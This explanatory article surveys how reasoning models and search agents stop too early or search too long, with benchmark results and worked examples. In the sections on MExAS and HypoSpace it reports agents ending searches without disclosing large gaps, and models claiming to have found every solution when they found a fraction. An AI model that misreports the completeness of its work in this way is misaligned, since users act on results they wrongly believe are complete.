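# Early stopping and recency bias in multi-step language model reasoning, and whether staged checking helps

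## How a multi-step run ends, and two ways it goes wrong

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Models built for reasoning write a long stretch of intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before giving their answer. Many can also search the web, run code or read files along the way. A single question can lead to hours of this work, which has to end at some point.

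The end of a multi-step run commonly goes wrong in two ways. The model may stop as soon as it has a plausible answer, even though it could have found a better one, or its final answer may rely too heavily on whatever it found last. The opposite errors are just as real. The model may keep searching long after it has the evidence it needs, or stick with whatever it found first. Fixing one error can easily cause its opposite, so anyone who builds or judges such a system has to watch for all four.

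### The loop and its exits

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, carries out a run, which covers everything from the question to the submitted answer. A program called the harness sends the model a prompt. The model's reply either requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or addresses the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In this basic loop, the harness treats the first reply without a tool call as the end of the run, and nothing checks whether the work is complete.

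Some runs end because they hit a limit on tokens, turns or tool calls, which is called the run's budget. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes a label on every response that shows how it ended. The label "end_turn" marks a natural end, "max_tokens" marks a reply that reached its token limit, and "pause_turn" marks a series of web searches or similar calls that reached its iteration limit, ten by default. Anyone reading logs should check this label first, because a larger budget may be enough to fix a run that hit a limit but won't help one that stopped by itself.

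A run can end naturally and still fail. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which evaluated agents on 100 research tasks, includes a run labeled "end_turn" that the model qwen3.7-max ended itself after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent had sketched a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping, and said it was ready for the next instruction. It had written no experiment code, and it scored zero.

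Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) find fault with each of the usual stopping rules in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*. A fixed number of steps is too many for easy questions and too few for hard ones. A token budget limits the amount of reasoning without regard to whether more would help. A model's own report of its confidence is least reliable on the hardest questions, where it matters most.

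### Stopping is a prediction

In a reasoning model, a special end-of-thinking token separates the chain of thought from the answer. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and the end-of-thinking token competes with all the others. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, write the chance of stopping at step t as

p(t) = π(end-of-thinking token | everything before step t),

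where π is the model's probability distribution over the next token. Ordinary training on example solutions shapes this number along with everything else. Where an example goes on with some token z, the training loss is −log(1 − p(t)) − log q(z), with q(z) the probability of z given that the model does not stop. The first term teaches the model to keep going and the second teaches it what to write. A model therefore picks up its stopping habits from the examples, together with their mathematics and their prose style.

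Even a small chance of stopping at each sentence end adds up over a long chain. If the chance were 2% at each of 100 sentence ends, only about 13% of runs would continue past all of them. A harness usually samples tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, so the same question can produce a short run one time and a long one the next.

Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, turn the competition into a stopping rule. At the end of each sentence, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the best continuing token and that of the end-of-thinking token. They end the reasoning when this margin falls to a threshold, usually 0.1. At a margin of 0.1, stopping is about 90% as probable as the best way of continuing. They reason that the margin narrows once the useful thinking is over. This is plausible, but the margin measures the model's readiness to stop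 and does not directly measure whether the answer is right.

Sometimes the prediction has little to do with the task. Anthropic warns developers that if they add text after each tool result, Claude sometimes returns an empty reply labelled as a natural end. The added text puts a user message after every tool call in the history, and Claude ends its turn to match that pattern.

When a run stops can determine whether its answer is right. A run may contain several candidate answers, which are any answers the model states along the way. Brown and colleagues cut a recorded chain of thought at many points and had the model give a short answer from each. On one question about a pie chart, the model correctly answered 107 degrees at 1,235 tokens. It later answered 106, then answered 107 every time from 1,573 tokens on. Stopping while it was answering 106 would have produced a wrong answer, even though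 the model had already given the right one.

Song and colleagues describe a less successful case. The model had to count the different values that 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 + 1 can take when brackets are added. It correctly listed the four values (144, 126, 122 and 121), but then considered the 14 possible ways of placing the brackets and answered 14. The user normally receives the last answer, which in this case was 14 instead of the correct 4.

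### Stopping too early and searching too long

Premature termination means ending a run when further search within the available budget would probably have given a better answer. Unused budget alone does not prove that a run ended prematurely, because there may have been no better answer that the run had a fair chance of finding.

Early stopping is unusually easy to identify in simulated shopping because the best product is known in advance. *CAVEAT* (2026), which tests agents in simulated shops that try to steer the buyer, calls this failure "premature search closure". In its hard version, all 50 failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought a product that met the requirements, though a better one was listed further down. Agents often stated that they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so these statements did little to show whether a run had succeeded.

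A run can also stop early without producing an answer. In *SciExplore* (2026), an agent searched for mutations in a particular gene linked to protein deposits in the brain. When the first page of results had no direct match, the agent concluded that no such evidence existed and ended the run without trying a synonym or a specialist database.

The final message may not show the user any of this. *MExAS* (2026) tests whether agents can find every relevant item in a large collection of documents. Of 200 runs by OpenAI's newest models, 184 ended with no acknowledgement that the search might be incomplete. One of the other 16 ended with a statement that the agent had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 acknowledged possible gaps far more often, in 72 of its 100 runs.

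Choosing a bad direction early is a separate problem. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) traces about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research questions, to the stage before the agent had found a reliable line of search. An agent searching in the wrong direction can use its entire budget and still fail, and persisting only takes it further in that direction.

Over-search, the opposite of premature termination, means continuing to search after finding the evidence needed for a correct answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more economic definition, in which a system over-searches when its use of resources grows out of proportion to its gains in correct answers. By that definition, a system can over-search while its accuracy is still rising. How much over-search is tolerable depends on the use. A casual chat calls for stopping early,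 a medical diagnosis can justify a long search, and the idea of searching too much hardly applies to legal research, which demands exhaustive coverage.

To estimate how much better stopping could help, Song and colleagues forced one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to answer at the end of every sentence and picked the best stopping point in hindsight. Average accuracy rose by 8% and the thinking used 72% fewer tokens. This is an upper bound, and probably too high, since picking the best of many stopping points also rewards lucky guesses. Without hindsight, their stopping rule lowered the same model's average on mathematics and science from 83.7% to 79.7%, but raised its average on tool-use tests from 84.3% to 86.6%. The rule was meant to reduce over-search, but it probably also caused some premature termination.

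### Late evidence and last versions

Recency bias means giving an item too much weight because it came late. Primacy bias is the same mistake with items that came early. The items may be documents, tool results or the model's own candidate answers.

Choosing a late answer over an early one is often right, because the late answer can draw on more reading and the extra steps are largely meant to catch mistakes. The last answer was right in the pie chart example and wrong in the bracket example, but neither example shows that the model favoured an answer because it came late.

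A bad last answer can also have a simpler cause: the software returns whatever came last. In the agent framework Strands Agents, a run ends normally when the loop exits and returns the model's final message. Anthropic's sample code for resuming a run after a pause sends up to five requests and returns the last response, which holds only the final part of the turn. If the good material was in an earlier part, the user never sees it, and no model has compared the parts. Anthropic advises developers who want the whole turn to keep the earlier responses too.

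The two problems need different fixes. If the harness discards good candidates, the developer can make it keep them. A stronger fix is a majority vote, in which several separate runs answer the same question and the harness returns the most common answer, so order within a run no longer directly determines the final answer. If the model itself gives too much weight to late material, keeping every candidate will not be enough as long as that model reads them in the original order and picks one.

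### The Philipsburg question

*One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes two runs on the same question that show an early stop step by step. The agent can reason, search or answer. Each search uses one unit of budget, reasoning uses none, and answering ends the run. To answer the question, the agent must first work out who captured Malakoff, a fortification, and then find when those people arrived in the region around the town of Philipsburg. The correct answer is 1625. In each run the agent may search up to six times.

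The first agent, Search-R1, looks up who captured Malakoff and finds that the French did, in 1855, during the Crimean War. It then searches for the history of Philipsburg and finds that the town is the capital of Sint Maarten and that the Dutch founded it in 1631. The agent reasons that this date appears to answer the question and submits 1631 with four searches left. The date is accurate for the Dutch, but the question is about the French.

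Sun and colleagues trained the other agent, AnySearch, under varying budgets. It finds the same two facts with its first two searches. It then notes that 1631 is the date of the Dutch founding, while the question is about the French. A third search, on French settlement in Saint Martin, shows that the French were there by 1625. A fourth confirms the date, and the agent answers 1625 with two searches left.

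Search-R1's run fits the definition of premature termination well. Because AnySearch is a different model, the comparison shows that a better answer was available within the budget, but not that Search-R1 would have found it if made to continue. Most people would call AnySearch's fourth search checking, though it could also be called over-search, since the third had already produced the right date. The agent couldn't have known beforehand that the check would change nothing.

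An agent can leave part of its search budget unused and still give the expected answer, as another example from Sun and colleagues shows. The question asks for the religion of the inventor of the polio vaccine, with three searches allowed. AnySearch stops after two and gives the expected answer, "Jewish". Search-R1 uses all three. It finds first that Jonas Salk described himself as a secular humanist, then that his parents were Jewish immigrants, and answers "Secular humanist", which is marked wrong. Favoring the earlier finding looks a bit like primacy bias, but the agent's stated reason was that it would go by Salk's own beliefs, which is a defensible reading of the question.

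Neither Philipsburg run shows recency bias, so the following ending is invented. Suppose AnySearch had also used its fifth search and found an undated travel blog with no references that puts the French arrival in 1648. The agent then answers 1648, even though two decent sources agreed on 1625. Over-search led the agent to the bad page, and recency bias may have made it favor that page over the two earlier sources.

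Recency bias may not be the cause, because the agent might simply trust travel blogs too much. One way to check is to give the model the same five results with the blog at the top. If it now answers 1625, position made the difference. If it still answers 1648, the fault is in how it judges sources. An agent with primacy bias might instead use all six searches and find the French date, but still answer 1631 because it saw that date first.

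### People do this too, up to a point

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956 for searching through alternatives until one meets a threshold of acceptability, then stopping. He did not mean it as a criticism, because settling for a good option is sensible when finding the best one takes more information or computation than anyone has. A model that satisfices may be doing the right thing unless its threshold is too low for the job or the user asked for the best option.

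Radiology offers a closer and more worrying parallel. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss another. The traditional name for this, "satisfaction of search", implies that the reader is satisfied and stops looking. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes how cognitive scientists came to prefer the second, more neutral term. Early stopping had mixed support as an explanation. Finding one target may also prime people to look for similar ones, or use up attention and memory they need to find the next.

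Newer evidence again points to early stopping. In *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), 60 untrained people tried to find all the see-through faces hidden in pictures of forests. They found 58.3% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1% of those that appeared with an easy one. When they missed a faint face, they searched for an average of 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one, and 16.5 seconds if the faint face was alone. Detection also dropped in a small group of 18 radiologists, from 68.5% to 50.0%.

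Language models may not stop early for the same reasons people do. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested models that can read images on a related task, counting one to four letter Ts among Ls. If finding one target made the models worse at finding the rest, they should have undercounted, but Claude Opus 4.8 got the exact number in 96.7% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 99.3%, with no significant bias towards low counts. Both used more reasoning tokens on more crowded displays.

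The test was easy in some respects. People can take in up to about four items at a glance, and Wick collected no human data on the task. Counting letters in a single image is also very different from opening web pages one after another, so the result does not rule out early stopping in the shopping agents that never left page 1. It does mean that a finding about radiologists cannot replace a test of the model itself.

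### Four remedies

Forced continuation blocks a model's attempt to stop and makes it reason or search further. Budget forcing is one such technique for chains of thought. A re-check adds a stage that examines a candidate answer again before the harness accepts it. An evidence requirement is a stopping gate, a condition separate from the model's own decision to stop that a run must meet before it may end. For example, *HALT* (2026) uses a signal of evidence coverage to catch both early stops and needless searches. Consolidation adds a last stage that compares the candidates or evidence from the whole run and produces one answer.

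## Measuring whether a run stopped too early

All four remedies take time or money, and making a model search for longer is a waste if it had already found what it needed and misread it. So before choosing a remedy, a developer has to establish that runs are stopping too early. Neither the length of a run nor the correctness of its answer is enough to show this. A short run may just mean an easy question, and a model can read every relevant page and still draw the wrong conclusion. A model can also stop too early and still give the right answer, by guessing or by remembering it from training.

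### The test

A run stopped too early if it had the budget to reach evidence it left unread, and if using more of that budget would probably have improved its answer.

Testers can only check for unread evidence if they know what the evidence is. This is easy when they built the question around particular documents or hid a better product on a later page, as in CAVEAT's simulated shops. It is harder on the open web, but if a second agent finds the missing page with the same tools and budget, as AnySearch did for the Philipsburg question, the page was at least reachable.

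Finding out whether more searching would have helped requires an experiment. The developer restores the run to the point just before it ended and lets the model continue with its remaining budget. The developer repeats this several times because sampling can make the same run continue differently. The experiment also needs a control, in which the model answers again from the same point without searching. If the answer improves just as often in the control, the improvement came from answering again rather than from the extra searching.

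Most evaluations don't go this far and rely on ordinary logs, which can show how often the agent found the needed evidence, how often it was right after finding it, what it did next, and whether it told the user about any gaps. These measurements can rule out many other explanations, but they can't prove that a particular run stopped too early.

### Recall and conversion

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. The agent starts from one paper and has to follow citations to the papers that hold the answer, one for 568 of the questions and two for the other 443. The needed papers are at most two citations away, among an average of 311 candidates. The researchers made sure that the agent could open every one of them, so it could in principle have reached any evidence it left unread.

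Each run has a limit of 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and 30 points for tool calls. A keyword search uses one point, as does looking up a paper's details, references or section headings. Reading a section uses five. Writing a private note or submitting an answer uses none. After every tool call the agent sees how much it has used. A run that hits a limit before submitting an answer counts as wrong.

For question i, let r = 1 if the agent read at least one section of every needed paper, and r = 0 otherwise. Let c = 1 if its answer was right. With n questions, the two main measures are

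recall = (sum of r) / n

conversion = P(c = 1 | r = 1) = (sum of r × c) / (sum of r).

Recall is the share of questions on which the agent found the evidence, and conversion is the share of those it then got right. Together with the agent's accuracy on the remaining questions, they account for its whole score:

accuracy = recall × conversion + (1 − recall) × accuracy without the evidence.

Researchers who study how people search images similarly distinguish targets a person never looked at from targets the person looked at but did not recognize.

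Recall can overstate what an agent has read, because opening one section of the right paper earns full credit even if the answer is in another section. Pooling all 19 models, Park and colleagues found that in 14% of the runs that earned this credit, the agent had read none of the passages that held the evidence. Conversion in those runs was 49%, compared with 74% to 78% in the others. Some apparent reasoning failures therefore occur because the agent did not read the evidence. Conversion also falls when an agent finds the right paper but keeps searching until it hits a limit, which is over-search rather than poor reasoning.

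### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions and each get 60 right.

Agent A finds the evidence on 60 of 100 questions and answers 54 of those correctly, so its recall is 60% and its conversion is 90%. It also answers 6 of the other 40 correctly. Agent B finds the evidence on 90 questions and answers 57 of those correctly, so its recall is 90% and its conversion is about 63%. It also answers 3 of the other 10 correctly.

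B made 33 of its 40 errors after reading the evidence, so its problem is reasoning, and better searching could fix at most the other 7. A made 34 of its 40 errors without having read the evidence. It may be stopping too early, but it may also be running out of budget or searching in the wrong places.

According to the logs, 10 of those 34 runs used up their budget and 24 stopped on their own. When the developer resumes the 24, 15 end with the right answer. In the control, where A answers again without searching, 3 of the 24 do. Stopping too early therefore explains about 12 of A's 40 errors.

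Before making A always search for longer, the developer should also resume the runs that A got right, because more reading can make a right answer wrong. If 5 of those answers become wrong, continuing every run would gain 15 right answers and lose 5. The developer would then have to decide whether a net gain of 10 is worth the extra searching.

### What models do once they have the evidence

The table gives the AgentHop results for seven of the models. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for questions that need one paper and the second is for questions that need two. "Submitted at once" means the agent submitted its answer immediately after reading the last paper it needed.

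| Model | Recall | Conversion | Submitted at once | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 87% / 75% | 96% / 97% | 36% / 40% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 81% / 62% | 90% / 90% | 47% / 66% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% / 64% | 88% / 85% | 31% / 39% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% / 78% | 87% / 86% | 0.4% / 2% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% / 60% | 94% / 89% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 77% / 62% | 71% / 67% | 1% / 5% | 56.4% |
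| Kimi-K2.5 | 76% / 57% | 61% / 50% | 4% / 6% | 44.1% |

Park and colleagues sort the models into families by what they did at this point. The GPT models commit early, while the Claude models verify first, writing a note before submitting in about two thirds of cases. DeepSeek and Kimi over-search. After reading the one paper it needed, DeepSeek-chat kept reading in 93% of cases and Kimi-K2.5 in 77%.

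The extra reading doesn't seem to have helped DeepSeek-chat much. On questions that need two papers, it found both exactly as often as GPT-5.3 codex did, but it answered correctly in only 67% of those cases, compared with 90% for codex. It also submitted no answer in 14% of its runs, nearly always because it ran out of tokens.

The family labels are approximate. Park and colleagues call Gemini-3 Pro "balanced", but it submitted at once about as often as GPT-5.4 and had the highest accuracy of all. An immediate submission may still follow some thought, because the GPT models can reason internally before a tool call, and that reasoning doesn't show up as a note. The researchers acknowledge that these habits belong to the model and its provider's interface together. The label "over-search" is also a little unfair, because an agent can't know that it has the right paper, and the answer may be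 in a section it hasn't opened.

A more direct sign of early stopping is an agent that reads one of two needed papers and doesn't look for the other. Park and colleagues call this a premature commit and report it as a share of each model's failures to find both papers. In their detailed breakdown, the share was 35% for GPT-5.3 codex, 53% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.6, though their main text gives a lower top figure for the GPT models, 44%. Opus, which supposedly verifies first, has a higher share than codex because it had far fewer failures to find both papers. As a share of all 443 two-paper questions, premature commits come to about 13% for codex, 19% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Opus. Thinking before submitting evidently doesn't always lead an agent to notice that it has read only half the evidence.

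Even these may not all be premature terminations, because the GPT models had little budget left. On average, GPT-5.4 used 26.5 of its 30 points and codex used 25.2, leaving too few to read another section. Opus used 19.2 and Sonnet 16.9, leaving enough for two more sections. The GPT models finished in fewer turns and used fewer tokens, but the Claude models had more points left when they stopped. These figures are averages, so a developer would need the balance at the end of each run to tell which premature commits were avoidable.

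Two weaker models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, more clearly stopped too early. They spent fewer than 10 points on average, and Gemma never opened a paper in 29% of its runs, Qwen in 45%. When they read a paper that wasn't one of the needed ones, they submitted an answer immediately afterwards about 60% of the time. Their accuracy was 19% and 13% respectively, below the 25% expected from guessing. More searching might not have helped, though, because they usually got the answer wrong even when they found the evidence.

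### Why the early committers still scored higher

Both GPT models beat both Claude models, so committing early was not a net loss here. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, which could have favored it, but it scored the same 79% on 91 questions that a different model wrote.

Estimating roughly from the published figures, Opus answered about 726 questions correctly after reading all the needed papers, and codex about 662. But codex answered about another 172 correctly without reading all the papers it needed, while Opus did so for only about 57.

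Memory alone can't explain this, because with no tools Opus got 55% of the questions right and codex 49%. Reading one of two papers may be enough to eliminate the wrong options, and codex may be better at that. Unfinished runs probably matter more. Opus hit the token limit before submitting in 6.7% of its runs, and each of those counted as wrong, while only 1% of codex's runs ended without an answer. Among runs that submitted an answer, codex and GPT-5.4 were each right 83.3% of the time, and Opus 83.1%. That comparison favors Opus somewhat, because the runs it failed to finish were probably on harder questions. Still, most of its deficit seems to come from unfinished runs.

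Early commitment therefore helped partly because the token limit was tight and the questions were multiple-choice. With a looser limit, Opus might well have come out ahead. A correct answer that the agent can't support is also much less useful in legal work than on a multiple-choice test.

Searching for too long can hurt accuracy even more. Gemini-3 Flash got 57% right without tools but 55% with them, because more than a quarter of its runs used up their tokens before it submitted anything.

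### When the task is to find everything

An agent that stops early can still get a multiple-choice question right, but it can't do well when asked to find every matching document. In *MExAS*, agents searched ten collections of legal, medical, programming and fact-checking documents, and about one document in twenty matched the request. One task was to find every clinical note that contained a medical error. Two OpenAI models ran in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. All three are newer than any model in AgentHop. Each agent did 100 runs, each on a random half of one collection.

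The researchers also gave each agent 100 documents per task, half of them matches, to see whether finding the documents was harder than judging them. They scored both versions of the task by precision (the share of returned documents that matched), recall (the share of all matches that the agent returned) and F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are.

| Agent | Recall when searching | Recall when handed the documents | Precision when searching | Tokens used, relative to the documents searched | Cost of all ten tasks |
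|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 93.2% | 64.9% | 0.06× | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 69.6% | 93.0% | 65.0% | 0.08× | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 93.4% | 60.9% | 2.56× | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | not tested | 43.5% | 1.61× | $29 |

When the three agents were given the documents, they scored an F1 of 92.9% to 94.0%. When they had to search, the best of them, Opus, scored 64.4%. This drop slightly overstates the problem, because half of the documents they were given were matches, which left fewer chances for false alarms, and because an AI judge later attributed 58.5% of a sample of false alarms to errors in the original labels. Recall is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common the matches are. With search, recall was still 30 points lower for GPT-6.1-Sol and 11 points lower for Opus.

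The researchers then checked how much of each document's text the models had received. For every document, they collected the five-word sequences that appear in no other document and looked for them in the output of the agent's tools. If none turned up, the model had never received the document's text. If at least half did, the researchers counted the document as "mostly shown". The method doesn't show whether the model used the text, but any developer with full logs and a fixed document collection can apply it.

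Checking whether the model saw the matches it missed separates stopping failures from judgment failures rather well. In the largest task, the agent had to search 290,956 pairs of statements and passages for every statement that its passage contradicted. GPT-6.1-Sol looked at a sample, wrote a program with rules about negation, numbers and dates, and returned whatever the rules caught. It found 18% of the matches, and it had never seen 99% of those it missed. Opus split the same collection into 179 parts and had copies of a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, read them all. It found 80% of the matches, and for 2,345 of the 2,359 it missed, one of those readers had been shown most of the text. Making Opus read more would be pointless here, because the readers had already seen nearly all the missed matches and misjudged them.

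An agent can find a document without reading it. GPT-6.1-Sol's rules correctly picked out 1,523 documents that the model never saw, and rules are a sensible way to search a large collection, up to a point. The agent's response to larger collections looks bad, though. On this task, it was shown most of the text of 4,510 documents when searching a quarter of the collection, but only 1,338 when searching all of it. Across the ten tasks, its average recall fell from 80% on a tenth of each collection to 48% on the whole.

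The last row of the table suggests that GPT-6.1-Sol could have found more matches for the same money. GPT-6-Luna, a cheaper and weaker model that was made to read every document, found 80.8% of the matches for $29, while GPT-6.1-Sol spent more and found 62.8%. GPT-6-Luna also raised far more false alarms, and its F1 of 54.5% was slightly below GPT-6.1-Sol's 56.4%. The weaker model that reads everything is therefore the better choice for someone who must not miss a relevant case and will check each result, but not for someone who will act on the list unchecked.

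Opus sometimes read far too much. On the clinical notes, it used 25 times as many tokens as the notes contained and found 96.7% of the errors. GPT-6.1-Sol found 95.5% at less than a quarter of the price, with fewer false alarms. In one Opus run, the instructions the model wrote for its readers gave an expected error rate of about half the notes, but fewer than 4% had an error.

### Whether the agent admits the gaps

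A search that misses a third of the matches does less harm if the user knows the results are incomplete. In MExAS, Opus usually disclosed that it might have missed matches, and the Codex agents rarely did. Nearly all of the 16 Codex disclosures (6 from GPT-6.1-Sol and 10 from GPT-6-Astra) came on the largest collection. In 27 of the 28 Opus runs without such a disclosure, Opus still mentioned some limit of its method, such as having filtered by keyword.

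The agents with the worst recall also admitted least often that their results were incomplete. Admissions are a poor guide to how much is missing, since Opus made the most and missed the least, and the Codex agents' silence was almost no evidence that their results were complete. A developer can learn more by comparing the final message with the log. If the log shows that the model saw 2% of the collection and the message doesn't mention it, the message misleads the user, whatever the recall.

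Some models state that they have found everything when they haven't. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives models problems with many correct solutions and checks their answers against a complete list. In one problem, the model sees a single observation about how two parents' traits affect their offspring and has to list the logical formulas that fit. GPT-4o found 9 of the 40 formulas and claimed to have covered every possibility. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 and Grok-4 found 22, and both stopped because they judged that to be enough.

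These results come from a single problem, and the researchers classified the reasons for stopping by keyword. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may not be as bad. But a user can't see the mistake from the answer, because every formula on an incomplete list may be correct. In larger versions of two other tasks, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 gave only valid solutions but found just 58% to 79% of all the valid solutions.

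### Whether a bigger budget would have helped

GPT-4o left 31 formulas unfound, but that doesn't show it stopped too early unless continuing would have found more of them. When Chen and colleagues let models generate three times as many formulas on the hardest version of this task, the share of valid formulas found changed by −1.4 points for GPT-4o, +1.8 for Claude Opus 4 and −9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra attempts often produced duplicates or invalid formulas.

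They explain this with some simple probability. Suppose there are M valid solutions and a model produces solution h with probability p(h) on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of missing h in all N of them is (1 − p(h))^N, so the expected share of solutions found is

(1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))^N],

summing over all the valid solutions. If K favorites take up a share α of the probability, the expected number of different solutions found is at most K + N(1 − α). Take a model with 10 favorites out of 40 solutions, which it produces 99% of the time. In 40 attempts it will find at most 10.4 on average, and in 120 attempts at most 11.2. Tripling the budget buys less than one extra solution. Real attempts aren't independent, since the model can see what it has already proposed, but the basic problem survives. A model that keeps returning to the same ideas needs to search differently,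 and extra attempts alone won't make it do so.

A limit on web searches can also stop a run too early. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 difficult questions that require searching Korean websites, 300 written by people and 100 by Claude. Models were normally allowed ten searches per question, but the researchers also tried a limit of twenty on a mixed sample of 100 questions. Accuracy went from 29% to 28% for Gemma-4-31B-it and from 12% to 16% for K-EXAONE-236B-A23B. This makes it unlikely that the limit of ten was what held these two models back. It doesn't show that a higher limit is useless, because a change of one or four right answers could easily be luck in a sample this small.

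Doubling the search limit is also a different experiment from making an agent use the searches it already has. The larger limit matters only to runs that were already using most of their ten searches, and many of the failed runs were. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.2 searches when it was wrong and 7.1 when it was right. Hard questions lead to both longer searches and more mistakes, so this difference isn't evidence that searching causes errors. But it does mean that most of GPT-5.5's failures can't have come from giving up after two or three searches. A.X-4.0, a Korean model, shows the reverse pattern, with an average of 1.4 searches when it was wrong and 2.4 when it was right. That looks much more like stopping too early, so resuming failed runs would be most informative for A.X-4.0. Lee and colleagues did not include it in the twenty-search comparison.

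Changing the search engine cut Gemma's accuracy from 29% to 17%, a bigger effect than doubling the budget had. Evidence that an agent can find with one search tool may be out of reach with another, so a finding that a run stopped too early holds only for the tools the agent had.

Lee and colleagues also read the failed runs and found that agents often settled on an answer long before they stopped searching. One question required the agent to identify a television drama and find a song from its soundtrack. The agent started from the song clues, settled on the drama *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo* before checking the other clues, and spent its later searches looking for a song that fit. It returned a real song from the wrong drama. Such a run can look thorough if judged by its search count, even though the agent stopped considering alternatives near the start.

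## Why models commit to an answer early

The agent that looked for a song from the wrong television drama had settled on that drama long before it stopped searching. Committing to an answer and ending a run are separate events, and a model can do either too soon. It may settle on an answer before it has done the reasoning. Training may have taught it to keep its runs short. It may also rush to finish as the prompt, its earlier reasoning and any tool results fill its context, which is all the text it can take in at once. Some of the evidence for these explanations comes from experiments that changed the suspected cause, but much of it shows only a correlation.

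### Asking for the answer partway through

Brown and colleagues made a model answer the pie chart question from a shortened chain of thought. The same method can also show when a model settles on an answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stop the chain after every sentence, add the end-of-thinking token and a phrase that introduces an answer, and record the model's answer. A chain of n sentences yields a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. The model has settled on an answer once the answers stop changing.

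Suppose the series of answers for a six-sentence chain is C, C, B, C, D, D, D. The answer switches from C to B and back, then changes to D after the fourth sentence and stays there, so the last two sentences didn't affect it. Brief flips like the one to B are common, and Datta and colleagues also report figures that exclude them.

How early the answer settles depends heavily on the task. In tests of five open models, the answer never changed on 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions and 87% to 99% of tasks that asked the model to pick a tool. It stayed the same on only 8% to 31% of math problems with numeric answers. The paper's headline figure, that Qwen3-4B changes its answer on 32% of questions, is an average over these very different tasks. On the math problems, the same model changed its answer more than three quarters of the time, even with brief flips ignored.

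An answer that never changes may have been right from the start, in which case the rest of the reasoning only wastes tokens. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) compares two probabilities at each point in a chain, the chance that the answer is right if the model stops now and the chance that it is right if the model continues. Stopping improves accuracy only when the first is higher. If stopping now gives a 60% chance and continuing gives 80%, stopping is a mistake, however confident the model seems. Lower accuracy among long chains doesn't prove that the extra reasoning did harm, according to the paper, because long chains, like long searches, tend to come from harder questions.

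Cutting a chain of reasoning short shows when the answer stops changing, but not what the text before and after that point contributed. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) by damaging the text. They first located the sentence where the model's confidence in its answer rose most. Gemma 4 reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The researchers excluded every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so these weren't just easy questions.

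Scalena and colleagues then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition math problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they altered a fifth of those after it. This is causal evidence that the earlier reasoning largely determined the answer, though the comparison isn't quite even. When they altered the early text, they also removed everything after it, but when they altered the late text, they left the early text intact. The altered numbers could also include the answer itself, if the model had just written it down. The late text still had some influence, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

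An experiment on simple addition gives further causal evidence that written reasoning affects the answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) took three versions of one model from successive training stages and gave each version the reasoning the others had written. All three were more accurate when they answered from the final version's reasoning. Swapping the reasoning would have made no difference if each version had already settled on its answer when it read the question.

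### Early answers that are wrong

Early commitment matters most for accuracy when the model settles on a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines multiple-choice errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was leading by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead until the end. In the other two thirds or so, the wrong option took its final lead later.

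Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, had models answer each question directly and then again with full reasoning. Qwen3-8B's direct answer was wrong on 42% of questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. After full reasoning, it repeated its wrong answer on 61.9% of those, or about 26% of all questions. It repeated 26.2% of its initial errors on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and 35.5% on DetectBench, a test of finding clues in a text. A model with ten times as many parameters did little better on MuSR, repeating 58.7% of its initial errors.

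These figures don't show that the first answer caused the second. A misleading question can produce the same mistake twice, even if the first attempt has no influence on the second. The gap between the two benchmarks is also an imperfect measure of how strongly models stick to their first answer, because the number of options differs. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, while some MuSR questions have only two, so a model that gets one of those wrong twice must give the same wrong answer both times.

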